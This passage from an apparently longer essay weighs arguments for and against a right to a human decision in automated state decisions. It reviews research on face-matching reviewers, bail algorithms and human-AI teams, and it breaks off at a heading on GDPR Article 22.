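But a possible payment from public funds years later gives an employee little reason to open a file today. A detective who must swear to a match under his own name has a reason to check it. Holding people personally responsible works only if they could have acted differently. Blaming a clerk who can't split a merged record does nothing to correct it, and it protects whoever designed the system.

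Involving many people doesn't guarantee that one of them will take responsibility. In the dispute over American voter rolls, federal, state and county officials all took part, and the decision kept passing to someone else. Accountability therefore requires a named person with power over the system and its results, though she doesn't have to decide every case herself.

### A judge who could be judged

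Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for a reason to keep human judgment that would still hold as machines improve. They expect the argument that humans catch disastrous errors to "wear thin" with better technology. They instead propose role-reversibility, the principle that people who judge others in a democracy should themselves be open to the effects of such judgments. A juror can recognize that she might have been in the defendant's place, and might be one day. They consider this one of the best reasons for keeping juries, though they don't claim it is why juries came about. On their view, the legal system won't be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

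On this argument, a machine's verdict might be objectionable even if it were perfectly accurate. If citizens govern themselves, a verdict is something equals do to one another, and a machine isn't their equal because it can't go to prison.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that role-reversibility is necessary when humans judge, but replies that it matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same ends without it. For example, we want legislators to pay the taxes they impose, partly so that they don't write exemptions for themselves. Software pays no tax and gains nothing from an exemption, so it may not need this restraint.

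Many human officials would also fail the test. An immigration officer born in the United States can't legally be deported, even though he helps deport others. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that this is a reason to choose some decision-makers differently, perhaps more like jurors. That position would be consistent, but it would require much more than having a human in the loop.

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that the principle makes mercy easier, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in theory. A program can be set to reduce one prison sentence in ten, and a prisoner it releases early is as free as one released by a judge. Their claim has to be that this kind of leniency isn't mercy, because mercy comes from someone who could have needed it. It is hard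 to say whether prisoners should care about the difference.

A person may reasonably claim a right to ask for a pardon from someone able to grant one, even though nobody has a right to be pardoned. Huq therefore goes too far in objecting that mercy can't support a right because, by definition, nobody is entitled to it.

### When a rule misfires

A rule gives the wrong result when its wording covers a case that its purpose doesn't, or the reverse. A person can notice this and make an exception. *Against the Dehumanisation of Decision-Making* (Noto La Diega, 2018) gives a British example. Parliament rejected amendments to exempt poppers, a recreational drug, from the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, so it apparently meant to ban them, and some police forces enforced the Act that way. But the government's advisory council on drugs then explained that poppers fall outside the Act's definition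 because they affect the nervous system only indirectly, and they remained legal.

Noto La Diega concludes that applying a rule always involves interpreting it. He argues that nobody can sort the easy cases for software from the hard ones for people in advance, because a case's difficulty depends on its circumstances. In Denmark's land registration system, for example, a deed goes to a caseworker if the program can't carry out one of its checks. But the program automatically registers a deed with every field filled in correctly, even if the seller's nephew pressured her into signing it.

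Huq argues that under many laws there is no point in having a person listen to a new reason, because the law lists the relevant facts in advance and the new reason can't change the outcome. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is a closed rule of this sort, whereas an instruction to drive reasonably leaves open which facts count. Huq also argues that even an open standard tends to turn into narrower rules once officials have applied it to thousands of cases.

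He also warns that discretion harms some people. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which had worked like a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some districts, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. A judge with discretion can make an exception for a defendant who reminds her of her son and deny one to an equally deserving defendant who doesn't.

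The point about closed rules is a good one against people who want exceptions, but it doesn't apply to mistakes about identity. If a benefit is limited to people earning under a certain amount, hardship doesn't make someone earning more eligible. But eligibility does depend on whether the salary on file belongs to the claimant, and a closed rule doesn't settle that.

The balance between rules and discretion may change as machines make more decisions. Re and Solow-Niederman contrast "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, with "codified justice", and expect AI adjudication to encourage a shift towards the latter. If legislators write more closed rules because software can apply them, people will be able to make exceptions in fewer cases. Citing those rules as proof that people aren't needed would then be circular.

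### A fair chance to challenge

Some scholars care less about who makes the original decision than about what happens when somebody disputes it. Danielle Keats Citron and Frank Pasquale proposed applying due process, the law's requirements for fair procedure, to automated scoring. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions, based on due process but adapted to the technology. They want this right to supplement rules that govern whole systems, the focus of most recent American proposals.

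The idea of correcting a computer's records is older than machine learning. In 1972 the US government convened a committee on computerised records. Its report recommended a right to correct inaccurate entries and became the foundation of later privacy legislation. The committee was worried about wrong data, which a faultless algorithm would not fix.

Huq doubts that individual challenges make a system fairer overall. He imagines appeals both from the Catherine Taylors, whom the machine refused by mistake, and from "Elizabeth Taylors", whom it refused correctly. A reviewer can't always tell them apart. In an invented example, a program refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. Half of those 50 appeal, and so do a tenth of the other 950, which makes 25 Catherines and 95 Elizabeths. A reviewer who decides 80% of each group correctly will approve 20 Catherines and 19 Elizabeths, so the total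 number of errors falls from 50 to 49. If the reviewer is right only 70% of the time, the total rises to about 61.

The numbers are less discouraging if some errors are worse than others. A family wrongly refused housing usually loses more than the state does by housing someone who didn't qualify. Huq replies that when the budget is limited, an undeserving applicant may take a needy one's place. That is true of housing, but paying a pension to someone who really is alive doesn't take a place from anyone else.

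More importantly, the reviewer's accuracy depends on the question. Catherine and Elizabeth are hard to distinguish if the issue is how dangerous or deserving they are. But in many disputes about identity, the person affected has strong evidence that is easy to check, such as a passport or, if records list her as dead, her presence at the counter.

Huq's worry about who appeals is harder to answer. He expects wealth, knowledge and social class to predict who appeals better than the merits of the case do. Levesque (2024) calls the exemption of elites from automated treatment "analog privilege". Levesque's examples are legal services, where the well-off get human representation, and content moderation, where a select few get human review. A right to contest could easily become another such privilege. Human review before a decision takes effect costs more but avoids this problem, because it doesn't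 depend on anyone complaining.

### Huq's case against a general right

These objections are part of Huq's wider argument against a general right to a human decision when the state gives people benefits or imposes burdens on them. Huq considers four possible justifications for such a right and thinks none of them supports it.

The law doesn't promise anyone a correct decision, only a process that keeps errors to an acceptable level. Courts convict people on proof beyond reasonable doubt, knowing that they will sometimes convict someone innocent. Accuracy is the most obvious reason to want a human to decide, but whether people or machines make fewer errors is an empirical question, and Huq expects machines to do better at many tasks that both can perform.

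His second candidate is the interests of the person affected, which include taking part in the decision and giving reasons. Besides the problem of the Elizabeths, he fears that correcting files one at a time lets an agency put off repairing the data that causes the errors. He would rather the agency spent the money on testing the whole system.

Huq next considers the claims that the state must have reasons for what it does to someone and must treat that person as an individual. He replies that officials often act without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. A program does embody reasons, he argues, because its designers chose its data and aims, and they can't invent new reasons afterwards to suit a particular case. As for individual treatment, human judgment also relies on generalisations, and nobody objects that seat belt laws rest on statistics about drivers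 in general.

He concedes one point that matters for identity and ownership. Predictions can rest on statistics about groups, but findings about the past may need a different kind of evidence, at least if the state wants to deter wrongdoing. Suppose your laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. You can reasonably guess that it was blue at noon, but a friend who saw it then has better grounds. If the screen had been another colour, she would have believed something else, while your guess would have been the same. Punishing people on the basis of such guesses won't deter them, because the guesses don't depend on what they do.

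Many decisions about identity and ownership concern past or present facts, so the same test applies to them. A good fingerprint comparison passes, because a different finger would probably have produced a low score. A police search with no minimum score does badly, because it returns a list of faces whether or not the culprit is in the database. Matching on a common name also does badly. Telangana's records would have linked Syed Ali to a car whether or not he owned one, because the car belonged to another man.

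Huq doesn't think this concession supports an individual right, because deterrence is the state's interest rather than the accused person's, and because a machine can use individual evidence too. The first reason is weaker, because people have their own interest in not being punished on evidence that would have looked the same had they been innocent.

The last possible reason Huq considers is the effect on society as a whole. Automation makes state power easier to use, and requiring a human decision slows it down. Michigan's fraud software, for instance, could review claims from as far back as 2007. Huq accepts that this friction is sometimes useful, as with armed drones. People may also defer too readily to machines, which he would address with frequent audits. A human decision-maker can help the law adapt to new circumstances, though he thinks other institutions could do this as well.

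He also shares the worry that automation gives more power to states and large companies, but he doubts that scattered individuals can resist them with a personal right. Group rights might be a partial answer. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several forms of a group right to contest AI systems, and treats the people affected as holders of rights. In the Child Benefit case, families in Northern Ireland might have used such a right to challenge HMRC's reliance on flight data before each had to explain a trip home through Dublin.

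Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system shouldn't rely on flawed training data and should meet the industry's usual standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he says working out what this requires will take more research. This right would have suited the people Michigan accused of fraud, because a system with a 93% error rate is not well calibrated.

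Huq's approach would do less for someone whom a good system gets wrong. He says the most pertinent question about Catherine Taylor is whether the system that classified her was flawed, not whether it made an error in her case. That is a sensible way to choose between systems, but it is an absurd answer to a man whom the state has recorded as dead, because he is disputing the entry about himself and not the error rate. Huq allows audits and some verification after the decision, but he rejects a right to human review of individual cases.

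Even so, he would keep machines away from questions with too little data or nothing measurable to predict, and from decisions with an ethical component. In 2020 he thought machines wouldn't be able to make ethical decisions effectively for the foreseeable future. Language models have since become able to write a plausible judgment in a moral dispute, so his case for excluding ethical decisions now looks weaker. But this ability doesn't show that anyone should be bound by those judgments.

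### What counts as a human decision?

Even people who accept a right to a human decision have to say when someone has received one. *The right to human decision* reports that political bodies with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed such a right, including the African Union, the United Arab Emirates and Uruguay. It argues that several practical problems need solving before anyone implements the right, such as the unclear line between human and AI decisions.

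Huq points out that every machine decision already involves people, who choose the training data, set the goal and test the result. He therefore concludes that a right to a human decision makes sense only if it requires a person to exercise judgment after the machine has classified somebody. This leaves open whether that person should reconsider the whole case or only check that the machine followed the correct procedure.

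*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a design that is hard to classify even on this reading. A human and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second human breaks the tie. Suppose an officer compares a traveller with her passport photograph and thinks they match, but the program classifies them as different people. A second officer also decides they don't match, and the traveller is turned away. Without the program, the first officer would have let her through.

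A human approved the refusal, so the decision wasn't solely automated. But a traveller who had opted out of machine decisions could fairly complain that she got the wrong answer because of a machine. Human agency and accountability depend on whether the second officer looked properly at the face, and on whether she has to explain her choice to the traveller. Approval alone can't guarantee agency and accountability, though the design's proponents say the design does so because at least one person explicitly approves every outcome.

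Adam-Prassl says that the European right "has failed on all counts" and wants the law to involve people before, after and above the loop as well as in it.

The Child Benefit case suggests what this could mean in practice. Before the system ran, someone could have asked families how they travel and found out about the Dublin route. Afterwards, claimants needed a quick way to answer the accusation, and someone needed the power to halt all the suspensions once so many proved wrong. None of this would have required an official to think carefully about each of the 23,794 claims, though a payroll check on each would have helped.

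Adams-Prassl's verdict is about a legal right, and a badly designed right can fail people who have good reasons for wanting it. His remedies still give people a great deal of authority.

### A fingerprint and a will

Mercy and role-reversibility are almost irrelevant to a fingerprint comparison, because neither can change whether two prints came from the same finger. An examiner who imagines herself in the suspect's place should reach the same answer as one who doesn't, and if she wouldn't, that is a reason to replace her. If the software is just as accurate, the comparison itself doesn't need a human.

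The arguments from contestation and accountability would still hold, because a correct comparison can lead to a wrong determination. Suppose a clerk put two men's fingerprint cards in each other's folders. The software correctly matches a new print to the card, and the police arrest the man whose name is on the folder. He may be the only one with a reason to suspect the filing, so he needs a way to say so and someone with the power to correct the record. The dignity argument also applies, because it is degrading to be unable to tell anyone that the record is about somebody else, though few people feel degraded when a passport gate measures their faces.

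Deciding how to act on a correct match is separate from making the match. Knowing that a man is the person named in a deportation order doesn't settle whether to detain him tonight, while his daughter is in hospital. If the law leaves that to the official's discretion, the arguments from mercy and exceptions apply in full, however certain the identification is.

Decisions about ownership range from routine checks to questions of judgment. Registering a standard deed signed by a willing seller and buyer is much like comparing fingerprints, and it mainly needs a reliable way to correct mistakes. Deciding whether the law allows an uploader to use part of a song takes judgment. Noto La Diega cites research showing that algorithms often apply the law incorrectly, particularly on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. English courts must also use judgment when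 they decide whether it would be unjust to leave a mistake on the land register.

All the arguments for a human decision are strongest in the Hales' dispute. Daniel wants to tell someone what those eight years were like, and Ruth wants to explain why her mother left the will as it was. The judge may have a sibling and could one day be in either position. She has to give reasons, and a higher court can reverse her. *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge* (Farooqui, 2026) argues for that right as a way to protect fair trials. Even Huq's limit, which covers decisions with an ethical component, would prevent a machine from deciding this case.

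Ruth could still argue for a strict rule of always following a signed will. It would assure parents that their wishes will be carried out and spare families a trial. Under that rule, a program could decide the case once somebody had established that the will was genuine, and a human judge would also have to give Ruth the house. Daniel's complaint would then be with the legislators who chose the rule.

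## Do people decide these matters better, alone or as reviewers of a machine?

Ruth and Daniel Hale want a judge for reasons that have little to do with error rates. Many other people ask for a human reviewer because they expect a person to notice when the machine is wrong. Psychologists and economists have tested this expectation, mostly with bail hearings and photographs of faces. The reviewers have usually done worse than supporters of human review would hope.

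### The case for letting the machine's answer stand

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in The Regulatory Review that governments owe people a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Building on Huq's critique of a right to a human decision, he says an agency should compare the software with the officials it would replace. If the software does better on the points that matter, he thinks that counts against any right to have the officials decide instead.

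Like Huq, Coglianese thinks critics hold software to a standard that officials don't meet. Software may learn a bias from past human decisions, but its designers can in principle correct it mathematically, whereas an official's bias can be very hard to remove. People may also wait years for an official to decide. He adds that eBay settles disputes with a fully automated tool, and that customers who have used it are more inclined to return than those who never had a dispute. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the people with disputes may simply be the ones who trade most. A dissatisfied pensioner also can't go elsewhere, as an eBay customer can.

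Automation can save a lot of labor. Denmark's land registration program completed about 1.55 million applications without a caseworker in 2024. In England and Wales a caseworker completes about 11 applications a day, and at that pace the Danish work would occupy roughly 640 people for a year. The true number would be lower, because caseworkers there get the applications that software can't handle, but it would still be large.

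Software is also consistent. A program with fixed settings gives the same two photographs the same score every time, but people can change their minds for bad reasons. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites an experiment in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged. They changed 17% of their judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. But consistency doesn't help when the rule itself is wrong. HMRC's flight data would have produced the same error every year for families who came home through Dublin.

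Coglianese wants agencies to test software before using it and to audit it repeatedly afterwards. He also accepts that people may remain better at fundamental choices of value. His argument is therefore strongest where researchers have measured how well both people and machines perform, as they have for face matching.

### How well people match faces

*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office during a normal working day. The officers compared each student who came to their desk with a photograph shown on a laptop for up to ten seconds. About half the photographs showed that student, and the others showed a different student who looked similar. The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones.

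The real job is probably harder than the test. The test photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to pick each lookalike from about 17 students of the same sex, whereas an impostor can choose from everyone he knows. The officers in the research had done the job for more than eight years on average, but the longest-serving were no more accurate than the newest. In a later test with pairs of photographs, 27 officers did no better overall than 38 students, although they took much longer. The two groups together failed to match 29% of the pairs that showed the same person.

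The best algorithms make far fewer mistakes. In NIST's tests, the leaders missed only 0.20% of matching mugshot pairs. The Sydney officers saw different pictures, including deliberately chosen lookalikes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. A fairer test gives people and software the same faces. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 78 difficult pairs to 129 people in the United States, who got 65.3% right (guessing would get 50%). A neural network had judged every pair correctly.

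*Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result. The software was right about all 160 pairs of faces, while a pilot group of 30 people had averaged 64% on the same pairs. Researchers often choose pairs that people find hard, so the gap between software and people may be smaller at a passport desk.

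Some people are much better at matching faces than others. A few of the Sydney officers scored 100% on a test while others scored below 70%, and specialist facial examiners reliably beat untrained people. Software also makes some mistakes that anyone would notice, such as matching a man with a woman, so a human reviewer can catch some errors if she looks for them.

Impostors are rare at a border, which makes them harder to catch. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment in which people missed a quarter of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of them when only a tenth were. A later experiment found no significant effect of rarity, but it included only two mismatched pairs in its rarest condition and four in the next, too few to show whether rarity affects accuracy.

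### What a supplied answer does to a reviewer

In most offices the reviewer sees the machine's answer before giving her own. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave each of 376 volunteers a paper booklet of face pairs and asked how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. Some booklets contained only the faces. In the others, each pair was labelled "same person" or "different people", and the volunteers believed that a computer or another human had made this decision. In fact, each pair was labelled "same person" in half of these booklets and "different people" in the other half.

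Volunteers were more likely to judge that two faces belonged to the same person when the label said "same" than when it said "different". They did so wrongly 25% of the time with a "same" label and 17% with a "different" label. When the faces did belong to one person, they judged correctly 72% and 66% of the time, respectively.

The labels might have made people look less carefully, or they might have changed how much resemblance people wanted to see before saying "same". Signal detection theory, a method for analysing such judgements, can separate the two explanations. Let *H* be the share of true matches that someone accepts and *F* the share of false ones, and let *z* convert a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

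sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity measures how well a volunteer distinguishes pairs of faces that show the same person from pairs that don't. The criterion measures how much resemblance she needs before she answers "same". Sensitivity was 1.24 with "same" labels and 1.38 with "different" labels, a difference small enough to be chance, but the criterion clearly rose, from 0.05 to 0.27. The volunteers could tell the faces apart about equally well with either label, but they needed more resemblance to answer "same" when the label said "different". Telling reviewers to look harder may therefore do little good.

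The label influenced volunteers just as much when they believed it came from a person, even though 18% said they did not trust other people to identify someone, compared with 8% for computers. In this task, automation bias seems to be part of a wider habit of deferring to an answer that has already been given. Officials have the same problem when they countersign a colleague's decision as when they countersign a program's.

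In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), people followed labels on the screen even when told to ignore them. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that labels had more influence when the faces were masked and the task was harder.

### Errors caught and errors added

The labels in these early experiments were wrong far more often than a modern system would be. Hua and colleagues came closer to real use. Participants saw a pair of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, recorded their own answer, and then saw the system's answer before giving a final one. The real network had made no mistakes, so the researchers reversed its answer on six of the pairs closest to its threshold. They truthfully told participants that the system would be right 92.3% of the time.

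With the system's help, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. It would have been 92.3% if everybody had accepted every answer.

The published counts cover 10,062 judgements, and the system was wrong in 774 of them. Participants switched from a wrong answer to the system's right one 1,513 times, and from a right answer to the system's wrong one 138 times. Combined with the reported falls in accuracy, these counts imply that participants corrected about 200 of the system's 774 errors, or roughly one in four. But about 2,100 of their final answers were wrong, so they must also have rejected about 1,500 of the system's right answers. On this rough estimate, human review added seven or eight errors for every one it removed.

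Automation bias was therefore the smaller problem in this experiment. Participants lost far more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, and a warning not to trust the machine could have made them reject even more good advice. The totals don't show how much harm each error would do. If the corrected errors were wrongful arrests and the new ones were travellers sent to a second desk, an agency might reasonably accept the new errors to prevent the arrests. The participants were also amateurs and, unlike border officers, couldn't look at the faces again after seeing the system's answer.

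On the pairs that the system got wrong, people's own first answers were right only about 45% of the time, again by rough calculation. People tend to misjudge the same faces that software does, so a reviewer who has only the same two photographs is least reliable in the cases where the agency needs her to correct the system.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used software that made its own mistakes and was right about 93% of the time. In three experiments, with 94, 78 and 75 participants, people did much worse when the software was wrong than when it was right. In the first experiment they also did worse with a wrong answer than with no answer. At different points the researchers said the software was 95% accurate, said it was 70% accurate, or said nothing about its accuracy, but this made no significant difference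 to how well participants did. Some individuals did better than the software, but no group did on average.

Showing officers the similarity score behind each answer may not help them catch more errors. Mueller and colleagues tested people in London on 160 pairs, only 16 of which showed different people. Participants who saw only the verdict became more inclined to say "match", while those who saw only the score were less inclined to. Overall accuracy was about the same. Kokje and colleagues showed the score next to the verdict, which made people more certain but didn't help them catch errors. If officers are to use the score, it may be better not to show them the verdict. In Mueller's study, the software got every pair right but none of the 110 participants did, even though they knew it had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests.

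Police who search a database have a harder task, because the software has already selected the faces that look most like the culprit. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015) describes a test with real passport photographs and commercial software, in which people made an error on about half the candidate lists they checked. Passport officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day were no better than students.

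Stewart and Kukucka gave 149 people two invented investigations, each with a picture of a culprit and three similar-looking men, none of whom was the culprit. In one, the researchers gave each man a random confidence score. Participants thought the man with the highest score looked most like the culprit, but they were no more likely to pick him, and 110 of the 149 wrongly picked one of the three. In the other investigation, they most often accused whichever man supposedly had a record of similar crimes. Most participants did badly on a memory check, so careful professionals might do better. Some fingerprint examiners have suggested removing the scores and shuffling the list of candidates before anyone looks at it.

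### Professionals with the power to overrule

Only the face experiments bear directly on identity, and none of them concerned a land register or a copyright claim. The best evidence on professionals who can overrule an algorithm in real cases comes from bail decisions. It must be applied carefully to registrars and border officers, because they decide what is already true, whereas a bail judge predicts what someone will do.

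*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large American city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommends release or detention, but the judge can override it.

A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, if a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigns judges more or less at random, so lenient judges release some of the people strict judges would have detained,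 and the economists used those people's behaviour to estimate the missing figures.

In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% would have done better by overriding at random. On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while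 on release.

A recommendation can also change a judge's incentives. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation, and found that a lenient one increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One plausible reason is that the algorithm's advice gives judges an excuse if a release goes wrong. Officials in Telangana also had an incentive to agree with the program, since they had to supply evidence only when they disagreed.

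Public pressure doesn't seem to make judges better at deciding whom to detain. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) reports that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual rate, and misconduct rates among defendants hardly changed.

Experiments with other tasks show that people can find the power to intervene reassuring even when it doesn't improve decisions. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people to make predictions with advice from either an algorithm or an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and 7 percentage points more often if they could adjust its answer. But they were less likely to intervene when the advice was at its worst, and having a human in the loop made the decisions less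 accurate. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had people judge defendants in simulated cases and found that wrong advice from a supposed AI system affected their judgements.

The experiment in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026) is closer to how people now check a chatbot's work. Education experts corrected scores for student work that the researchers had deliberately made too harsh or too lenient and labelled as coming from a human or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the right answer if the score was labelled as AI. When it was too lenient, the label made no difference. The scores didn't come from a real language model, so the experiment shows how people respond to the AI label, not how well they find the mistakes such models make. If benefits officers behave the same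 way, they will be most reluctant to correct the software when its decision is too harsh.

### When the combination beats both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

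When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). The first row of this table gives the results from Hua and colleagues. The last two rows come from an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, in which the same group of volunteers used equally accurate AI for different tasks.

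| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching faces | 65.3% | 92.3% | 78.9% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it can't tell good answers from bad ones and so intervene at the wrong times.

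Nearly all of these experiments came before today's language models. If the pattern holds, it has become more worrying for human review, because every improvement in software adds to the tasks on which a reviewer lowers accuracy. But the results varied enormously, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final choice after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and the small gain (*g* = 0.22) could have been due to chance. Showing people an explanation, or the AI's confidence in its answer, made no significant difference on average.

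### Green's argument against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green finds that the vast majority of research suggests human overseers can't reliably protect the public from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility, as governments rely on them to do. He argues that rules requiring oversight also do harm, because policymakers who assume oversight works feel safe adopting algorithms, and both they and the companies that sell the software face less accountability when it hurts someone.

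Adding a reviewer may do harm even if she catches some errors. Suppose an agency's staff make 300 mistakes a year, and a new program would make 1,000. The agency would never let the program run alone, but adopts it because a reviewer will check its decisions. She catches a quarter of the errors, so the public suffers 750 mistakes a year instead of 300.

HMRC's handling of the Child Benefit case is close to an example of this. Staff suspended each payment by hand, which did little for the eligible families but gave HMRC an answer when auditors asked about automated decision-making.

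Later experiments mostly support Green on reviewers who look at the same material as the machine. They don't show that removing the reviewer is always better, since people with AI usually did better than people alone, and some agencies have no software good enough to run alone. Green and Coglianese could both accept the results from Hua and colleagues. Coglianese would say the results favour relying on the software once an agency has shown that it is better. Green warns against using an untested reviewer to justify adopting software. An agency could follow both by measuring the errors of the program, its staff and the two together before it chooses.

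### What makes a reviewer useful

The best-supported condition for human review to improve decisions is that the reviewer has information the machine lacks. The judges who beat the bail algorithm appear to have done so by using such information. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study in which an algorithm's predictions made radiologists' decisions more accurate on average only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's context. Police in Western Australia got extra information by speaking to the people their cameras had flagged. But extra information helps only reviewers who can tell what is relevant, and the weaker judges, who also had it, used it badly.

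Many designers suggest that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Kokje and colleagues cite early evidence that this makes people less likely to accept wrong answers, but say that it hasn't significantly changed overall accuracy in face matching. Participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment recorded an answer first, and many still abandoned it when the system was wrong. It may be better to keep the first judgement. Hua and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and machine judgements can beat either one, because neither has influenced the other. *The hybrid confirmation tree*, which brings in a second person when the first disagrees with the AI, relies on the same independence.

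More time to look at faces helps only a little. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, final accuracy was 77.6% when people saw the faces for two seconds and 79.8% when they saw them for ten. The Sydney officers spent much longer than the students on each pair but did better in only one of four conditions. More time is probably worth paying for when the reviewer can use it to find something out, for instance by phoning an employer, but not when she can only keep looking at the same pictures.

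Training has a mixed record too. Almost all the Sydney officers had taken a course that taught them to compare faces feature by feature, but they still matched faces no better than the general public. White and colleagues think training with feedback is more promising, though its gains are modest, and point out that officers rarely learn whether they were right.

Feedback can also lead people to rely too much on a machine. In one experiment that Kokje and colleagues describe, people practised with a system that was always right and received feedback on their performance. They relied on it more afterwards and made more errors when it began to give wrong answers. Reviewers should therefore practise on cases that include the machine's mistakes, so somebody has to collect those cases.

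Choosing the right people may achieve more than training them. Scores on face-matching tests vary widely between individuals and stay fairly stable, so an agency could test its staff and give the work to those who score highest. The bail study also suggests this, since years on the bench did not distinguish the good judges from the others. To identify good reviewers, a court or agency would have to check how each person's past overrides had turned out.

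Kokje and colleagues also suggest sending people only the cases that score near the software's threshold, where its errors cluster. This would save a lot of pointless checking. But people also find these faces the hardest, so the reviewer would need another document, a better photograph or the person herself.

### Checking a decision and hearing an appeal

In routine checking, a reviewer usually gets the machine's answer and the material the machine used. Someone who appeals can bring evidence that neither the reviewer nor the machine had. Jalil Richardson, for example, had time cards from his job that showed where he had been, which a detective could not have learned by comparing the two faces.

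A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 95 of every 100 matches like this one are correct, so the odds are 19 to 1 that the police have the right man. An officer looks at the same photographs and agrees. If the resemblance would have fooled her anyway, her agreement hardly changes the odds. The man then produces time cards. If such records are 100 times as likely to exist for an innocent man as for the culprit, the odds become 19 to 100, which is an 84% chance that the match is wrong. (The numbers are invented, and a forged time card would be worth much less.)

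Ownership decisions can also depend on evidence that the system doesn't have. Content ID compares audio, which doesn't show whether an uploader has a licence to use the song, and Telangana's vehicle records would not have included a photograph of the family's rickshaw. A reviewer can't make up for this missing evidence by studying the match more carefully.

The experiments on reviewers therefore give little reason to expect appeals to fail, but they don't show that appeals work either, because none of them tested one. After checking again, Haryana restored 65% of the pensions it had stopped, which shows that a second look with better information can find many mistakes. It doesn't show how often the officials decided correctly, or how many people never got a second look. Good evidence helps only if the official acts on it, as Bala Devi found.

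An official who hears an appeal can also be swayed by the answer already in the file, as Howard's volunteers were. She would be sensible to read the claimant's evidence and write down her view of it before opening the machine's result, though researchers would need to test whether this works for appeals.

A right of appeal does little for someone who, like the nurse Ana Ferreira, doesn't know that anything is wrong. A clerk checking the merger might look only at the name and birth date that led to the program's error. Ferreira's best protection would have been for the agency to test the program on pairs of people known to be different before merging any records.

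## What does the law reserve for people?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, is the closest thing to a general rule on automated decisions. It covers banks, employers, online platforms and most public offices in the EU, whatever kind of decision they automate. Narrower rules cover face matching, deleted posts and copyright claims. Nearly all of them depend on whether and when a person took part in a decision. Hardly any require the organisation to check whether that person catches mistakes.

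### Article 22, piece by piece

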